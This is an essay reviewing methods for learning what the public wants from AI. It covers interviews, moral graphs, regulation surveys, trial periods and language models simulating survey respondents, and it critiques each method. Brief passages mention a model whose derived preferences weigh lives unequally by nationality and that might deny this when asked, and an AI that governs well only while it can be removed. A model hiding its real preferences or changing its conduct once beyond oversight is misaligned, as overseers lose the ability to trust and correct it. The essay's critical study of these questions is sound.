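Claude then sorted people by the one thing they most wanted. The largest group, 18.8 percent, wanted to do better or more meaningful work. Another 13.7 percent wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, 13.5 percent wanted help organising their lives, and 11.1 percent wanted free time. Financial independence came next at 9.7 percent, followed by solving large social problems such as disease and poverty at 9.4 percent. The rest mostly wanted to start businesses, learn or make art.

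An AI that acted only on people's first answers would make them more productive but might not give them what they wanted. About 18 percent of interviewees complained that AI's time savings were illusory, and nearly all of them spoke from experience. A French freelancer said the balance of work and rest hadn't changed at all, because everyone now had to run faster to stay in place.

The follow-up question may have produced part of the shift from work to family, though. Asking people what answering email faster would make possible prompts them to name something beyond email. Almost any question about underlying hopes leads people to mention family, health or freedom, so the answers may make them look more alike than they are. Two people who both want more time with their families can still disagree about whether the government should guarantee them a job.

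The wording of the first question matters too. It asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal wish, and the magic wand let people wish without giving anything up. The answers therefore don't show that 90 percent of people care little about curing diseases. Sorting each person into one category also hides conflicts within a person. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

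Everyone in the study already used Claude and had found it worth using, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Sixty-seven percent of the interviewees were positive about AI overall. In Anthropic's separate survey of the American public, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People without that trust might reasonably object to a company's own model asking the questions and sorting the answers.

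A smaller collection of written answers gives some idea of what people say when no interviewer presses them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, by two Oxford researchers, analyses instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. The questionnaire asked for two to five sentences on how the model should always behave. The average answer was 40 words long, and half of the respondents finished the whole survey of about 20 questions within 13 minutes. The researchers therefore treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences rather than the result of much reflection.

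Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus. Others wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought were being censored. A model can't fully satisfy all of them, and a survey that offered "truthful" as an option would have hidden the disagreement. An interviewer could have asked each person what they meant.

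The researchers found no mention of democracy or of meaning in life. That isn't surprising in answers about how a chatbot should behave, but an AI that concluded people don't care about these things would make a serious mistake. The answers were also hard to sort. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people who sorted the same answers scored 0.49, and a language model and one of these people scored 0.55. If Claude sorted the interviews about as reliably, small differences between Anthropic's categories aren't meaningful, though the broad picture probably holds.

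### Values instead of outcomes

The reasons people give in an interview still have to be put into a form an AI can use. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a moral graph, a structure that records what people pay attention to when they make choices that matter to them. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted when they argued that reasons are more basic than preferences.

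Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of criteria that a person uses to make choices and that matter to her for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quiet reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement. "Pro-choice" isn't a value in this sense either, but wanting to help a person make her own decision without imposing an agenda is.

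Building the graph takes three steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks each participant how an AI should respond in a difficult situation. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, or for a time when they lived by it. It then writes the criteria on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
2. GPT-4 writes short stories about someone who moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, which applies only in that kind of situation.
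3. An algorithm called PageRank, which Google developed for ranking web pages, finds the values that come out on top. Suppose people judge patience wiser than strictness for a parent, and curiosity about the child wiser than patience. Curiosity then gets credit from both judgments, even if nobody compared it with strictness.

The team tried this on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. They considered a Christian girl who asks whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone who asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and almost no contradictions.

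Eighty-nine percent of participants felt that the process represented them well. The same share thought their own value was ranked fairly when they saw it beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. The process also gave weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers just counted votes.

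This method deals well with slogans, and it helps with the fifth premise by asking people about choices they have faced. The stories are its weakest part. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have been responding to the storytelling, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could check this by having the model write a second story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction, and showing it to a separate group. If that group also thought the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

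Participants saw cards from their own situation mixed with cards from the other two, and chose those they thought would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own situation and 38.3 percent of the rest. The team takes this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. Another possible explanation is that people approve of almost any value that sounds sensible, which would be a problem for a method meant to find the right value for each situation.

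The graph's arrows also show only that one value is wiser than another, not by how much, so the graph can be used to guide a conversation about homework but not to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of prosperity. Klingefjord and colleagues expect that the graph may do poorly in situations very unlike any that people have faced. They hope a superintelligent AI could extend it by proposing new values for people to check. The risk of people being swayed by persuasive stories would then be greater, because the AI would be a far better storyteller than GPT-4.

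### Rules that someone has to write now

Governments are already deciding how to regulate AI, so researchers can ask people about regulation without describing a distant world. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. For each of these uses, they saw pairs of invented proposals for regulation and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

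Safety had the largest effect. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as strong. Respondents preferred safety in all three areas and in every country, although in China the difference could have been due to chance. The countries differed more on the other questions. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones.

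There are good reasons to trust these answers more than answers about life under superintelligence. People know roughly what governments and companies are like, and the side-by-side format resembles the one that came closest to real votes in the Swiss study of citizenship applications. If a country holds a referendum on AI rules, researchers can use the result for a proper criterion test of the survey.

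But the proposals didn't include a delay or a cost, so the survey can't show how much innovation people would give up for safety. Someone might put safety first in the survey, then object when a safety rule delays a new cancer drug by two years. Researchers could learn more by adding a delay or a cost and varying it, as the Exxon Valdez survey varied the tax. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect preferences to change as people experience what AI does, because people who saw AI as riskier or less predictable cared more about safety.

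### Agreeing on how to decide

Some disagreements are too deep for a survey to settle, but people might find it easier to agree on a procedure for handling them. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested this by surveying about 1,000 American online workers for AI Safety Camp, a 2022 research programme. The respondents disagreed strongly about moral questions such as abortion, and more than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their minds within ten years. The researchers then asked them whether good social policy comes from each of seven sources, including democracy, debate between well-meaning experts, and thinking for a long time.

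On average, people approved of all seven procedures, and approved more when they imagined the procedure in a "good future", where everyone is smarter than the smartest people today, has all they need and considers every point of view. Approval fell when they had to suppose that the procedure had reached the opposite of their own moral view, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, people on average approved of every procedure except asking friends and family. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that an AI should follow a way of resolving moral disagreements instead of particular moral beliefs.

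This is encouraging, but support for a procedure may be weaker than it looks. Most respondents expected each procedure to produce results a little closer to their own view. If Ana thinks a long debate would prove her right about abortion and Ben thinks it would prove him right, both can support the debate, but at least one of them will be disappointed. People who expected a favourable result tended to approve more, but the correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation can't explain all of the support. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe also warn that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. None of the questions mentioned AI.

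Asking people about a procedure for making decisions avoids some of the difficulties of asking them about an imagined future. People have lived with elections, juries and arguments, so they can judge from experience whether these are fair, without having to predict how they would feel in a world without work. If they can keep using the procedure, they can also correct a bad decision, as voters do when they replace a government.

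The "good future", however, is also an imagined one. Nobody has lived among people who are all cleverer than today's geniuses, so respondents have to imagine how such people would argue. Someone who opposes abortion may not believe that wise and kind people would ever decide in its favour. If she still approves of letting such people decide, she may be picturing a result she can accept, which would be scenario rejection again.

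"Thinking for a long time" also leaves out who does the thinking, what they read and when they stop. If people partly construct their preferences as they think, two groups could reflect sincerely for years and settle on different answers. Choosing between kinds of reflection would then be much like choosing between futures, but with less idea of where each one leads.

The problem is worst when the procedure runs only once and an AI permanently carries out the result. A society that reflects for a century and then gives a powerful AI its final conclusions has chosen a permanent future, even if the survey question was only about how to decide.

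### Trying a change first

Sometimes people can try the thing itself instead of reading a description of it. A company that makes AI agents could use such a trial to learn when people want an agent to ask for approval. One group of users could spend a month with an agent that asks before every purchase, while another group has one that asks only above $50. The groups would then swap settings for a month, and each user would choose which to keep. These choices would be revealed preferences about something people had used, so the company wouldn't have to guess whether they meant what they said or could imagine the experience.

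Being able to reverse a change is very valuable. Suppose a change will make life either 10 points better or 10 points worse each year, with equal chances, and nobody can tell which from a description. Adopting it for ten years gains nothing on average. If people can try it for one year and then decide, the first year still gains nothing on average, but half the time they will keep the change and gain 90 points over the next nine years. Otherwise they will drop it. The average gain is 45 points, as long as one year is enough to judge and dropping the change loses no points.

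Both conditions often fail. Stockholm could switch off its congestion charge, and drivers could see within weeks how much traffic had fallen, but larger changes take longer to show their effects and are harder to undo. Finland's basic income trial, for example, paid 2,000 unemployed people for two years. The recipients knew the money would stop, which gave them a reason to keep looking for work, and nearly everyone around them lived under the old rules. The trial could show how some people respond to a temporary payment, but not what Finland would be like if everyone received one for life.

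Trials also leave some of the six premises untested. A city that tries a new policy learns whether its residents want to keep it, but it still has to decide what to do about the minority who don't. It also can't tell from the residents' votes how much better the policy would be for a hundred cities than for one.

Some futures, such as one in which an AI governs permanently, cannot by definition be given a real trial. A government could let an AI run the country for five years and then hold a vote on whether to keep it. Citizens would learn a good deal about how well it governs while it has to win that vote, but much less about how it would behave once nobody could remove it.

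## Language models that answer in people's place

A weekend forum can discuss 38 proposals, but an AI guided by public opinion would need scores for far more futures than anyone could ask people about. Konya and colleagues left most of their table for software to fill in. Language models are obvious candidates for this task because they can answer a question about any future that someone describes. A researcher creates a simulated respondent by prompting the model to answer as a given person or group would.

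In the simplest method, researchers give the model a short profile of a person, such as a 45-year-old married nurse in Ohio who votes Democrat, followed by the question and the possible answers. In a richer version, they also include the person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of an interview. They then compare the model's answer with the real person's.

### A thousand simulated Americans

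The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), took a personality test and played games in which they could share or keep real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

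People don't always give the same answers when they take a survey twice, so the study divided each simulation's score by the person's own consistency. Suppose a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers the second time. A simulation that matches 68 of her first answers scores 68/80, or 85 percent. The first version of the study reported a score of 85 percent on the General Social Survey (GSS). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is relative to people's own consistency and is not the share of answers the simulations got right.

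The team later revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations that had both the interview and the survey answers matched 72.8 percent of people's GSS answers, while people repeated 79.5 percent of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 92 percent, higher than before. But guessing the most common answer for everybody would have matched 59.3 percent and scored 75 percent.

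This way of scoring is also too generous when people have no settled opinion. If everyone answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, they would repeat their own answer half the time. Any guess would also match their answer half the time, so a useless simulation would score 100 percent. If Hausman is right that people invent their answers to unfamiliar questions, simulations could score very well on questions about imagined futures without predicting anything.

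The table compares the simulations with the participants. The error in the last row is the average distance from a person's choice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Demographic profile only | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (after two weeks) |
| Spread of answers, compared with participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
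| Size of effects in five experiments, compared with participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Error in games with real money | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (after two weeks) |

The extra information about what people said about themselves clearly helped the model predict their attitudes. It also made the simulated public more varied and less neatly divided into liberals and conservatives, though the division was still too neat. But it didn't help the model predict what people would do with money in the games, where no simulation did noticeably better than predicting the average choice for everyone (an error of 0.28).

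Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### New questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They built each simulation from a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. A simulation scored 1 for matching the person's answer exactly, and less the further its answer was from theirs on the scale. The full simulations averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

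Errors about individuals might cancel out when the answers are combined, but the simulations' averages were also off, by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from asking only ten people. A pollster can reduce sampling error by asking more people, but adding more simulations of the same kind won't remove the error in their averages.

The two teams used different models and scoring methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. The questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues removed GSS questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material. Questions about imagined futures are more like theirs, since few people mention superintelligence in an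 interview about their lives.

Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. The second of these errors could be dangerous in an alignment target. If a third of the public rejected a future but almost no simulated respondents did, an AI would wrongly infer a consensus.

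Simulations can have their own framing effects. Changing only the order in which a prompt lists a person's characteristics can shift the estimate for the whole public by ten points or more.

### Advice on what to pay

Researchers have also tried language models on valuation and choice surveys. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models predicted people's choices in energy surveys better than random guessing, but not well enough for practical use.

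Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey in which American households vote on whether to pay a stated yearly tax for cleaner rivers. Each model had to advise a household instead of answering as one. A scope test checks whether people will pay more for a larger improvement. A person who fails it may just have trouble with large numbers, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made a mistake.

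In all 600 trials of the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended that a household earning $75,000 vote yes, even at $3,000 a year for five years. But when the researchers asked it for the most a richer household should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes less often as the tax rose and passed every test of scope and income that the researchers could score.

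Yet the models valued the cleaner rivers at about four and six times what people in the original survey would pay. The models weren't simulating those people, so the difference isn't a failed prediction, but passing the tests doesn't show that the higher figures are right. Alexander and Kling couldn't run a criterion test because models make no actual payments to compare with their answers.

### From pairs of outcomes to a scale

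An AI that weighs risks needs scores for how much better one future is than another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) derived such scores from simple choices. They studied language models' own preferences, but the same calculation would work with choices made by people or simulated respondents.

They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They had 23 models choose between pairs of these, many times and in both orders. They then assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance that a model picks x over y is

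P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) about 84 percent and Φ(2) about 98 percent.

Suppose a model picks a cure for malaria over a new national park 84 percent of the time, and the park over a kayak equally often. If all the variances are equal, the cure is one step above the park and the park one step above the kayak, so the model should pick the cure over the kayak about 98 percent of the time. If it does, and the other pairs also fit, a single scale describes its choices. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a circle like the one among Ana, Ben and Carla.

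These scores depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which can differ from how much better the outcome is. Almost anyone would pick $101 over $100 every time, although the difference is only a dollar. Mazeika and colleagues partly dealt with this by including gambles. If the scale measures value properly, a 50% chance of $100 should score midway between $100 and nothing. The scores of more capable models came closer to this pattern.

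The team also asked about different numbers of the same thing, such as lives saved in a particular country. A logarithmic curve often fitted the results well:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 million to 10 million, so an AI that maximised these scores would give very little weight to the last 9 million people. Human surveys show a similar scope insensitivity. From such curves, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Because the curve is so flat at large numbers, a modest difference in utility corresponds to a large ratio of lives.

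### Six simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss an issue before they decide. A larger language model played all the citizens in the simulation, and they voted without discussion.

The procedure had three steps:

1. For each of 12,746 pairs of outcomes, the researchers drew six profiles from American census data, with details such as age, occupation and income. They made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random.
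2. The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, cast a vote as each citizen. If four of the six preferred the first outcome, the target for that pair was 67 percent.
3. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome with the target probability. They kept a fifth of the pairs for testing.

The smaller model's choices matched the majority of the simulated assembly on 73.2 percent of the test pairs before training and 90.6 percent afterwards. This is good evidence that developers can train a set of preferences into a model and have it apply them to new pairs of outcomes. Since no member of the public voted, the result doesn't show that the American public holds those preferences.

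Some design choices make the simulated citizens less likely to match the public. Assigning parties at random makes a Black Republican as common as a Black Democrat, and leaves out independents. The researchers also instructed the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans, which partly determined what each side would think. Six votes is also a very small sample. If 60 percent of all possible simulated citizens preferred one outcome, six drawn at random would still favor the other 18 percent of the time and tie 28 percent of the time.

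### "Equal" and "depends"

The models in these experiments had to pick one of two outcomes. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this forced choice matters for 24 language models. They asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, was more important, and used its answers to rank 16 values by its stated preferences. They derived a second ranking, its revealed preferences, from its choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

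When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose an option in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two sets of answers was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the model answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When they allowed these answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract questions, this removed weak preferences that forced choices would have counted as real. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. A low correlation between the rankings therefore needn't mean that a model acts against its values, and a high one may apply only to comparisons where the model didn't answer neutrally.

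Even the dilemmas reveal preferences only in a loose sense, because the models chose between actions in a written story, which is closer to answering a hypothetical survey than to buying something. A stricter test would be to give a model real tasks and observe what it does.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the ranking implied by the model's choices agree less with the stated one. A company that put the public's ranking into a model's instructions therefore couldn't assume the model would follow it.

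### Forecasting a change of mind

An AI that acts for decades would also need to know how public opinion will change. In the General Social Survey, 11 percent of Americans accepted homosexual relations in 1973, and 62 percent did in 2021. An AI that had permanently adopted the 1973 answers would have kept enforcing a view that most Americans no longer held.

Language models can forecast changes in survey answers to some extent. In a test on 16 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), they predicted changes between 2010 and 2024 with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a simple baseline, and got the direction right 94 percent of the time. The task may have been easier than it looks, because their training data presumably included text written after 2010.

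The models failed to predict an important reversal. GPT-4o predicted that acceptance of homosexual relations would reach 69 percent in 2024, but it fell to 55 percent. A score that measures only the direction of change can hide this mistake, since acceptance was still higher than in 2010. Some of the fall may reflect a change in how the GSS collected answers, and the fall may not last.

Even with a perfect forecast of public opinion, an AI would still have to choose whose opinion to follow. An AI with perfect foresight in 1973 could have acted on the views Americans would hold in 2021, but only by overruling most of the people alive at the time.

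### A perfect prediction of a survey

Suppose a future model predicts survey answers without any error. The answers themselves may still differ from what people would choose or value, so there are two errors to add up:

prediction − real value = (prediction − survey answer) + (survey answer − real value)

A better model reduces the first error but not the second. If people say they would pay $20 to protect a wetland but would really pay $15, a perfect simulation of their answers also gives $20, which is $5 too high. A simulation that gives $16 is off by only $1, but researchers who score it against the survey will rate it worse. Training it to improve that score will move its estimate further from what people would really pay.

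An accurate simulation also reproduces people's insensitivity to scope. If people offer the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, so does the simulation. A model that offers more for 200,000 may be giving better advice, but that advice is the model's own judgment rather than a report of what the public said.

For most imagined futures, researchers can't measure how far a language model's predictions are from people's survey answers, because nobody has been surveyed about those futures. They can ask people about a sample of futures, hide some of the answers from the model and see how well it predicts them. This shows how accurate the model is for futures that resemble the sample. But an AI that searches millions of futures for the highest predicted score is likely to choose one that is unlike anything in the sample and whose predicted score is too high.

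Before acting on simulated answers about a future, an AI could describe that future to real people and ask what they think. This would cost little because it would involve only a few futures, and it would reveal if the simulation had badly misjudged people's answers. A match would show that the model was good at predicting survey answers, but not whether people would want to live in that future.
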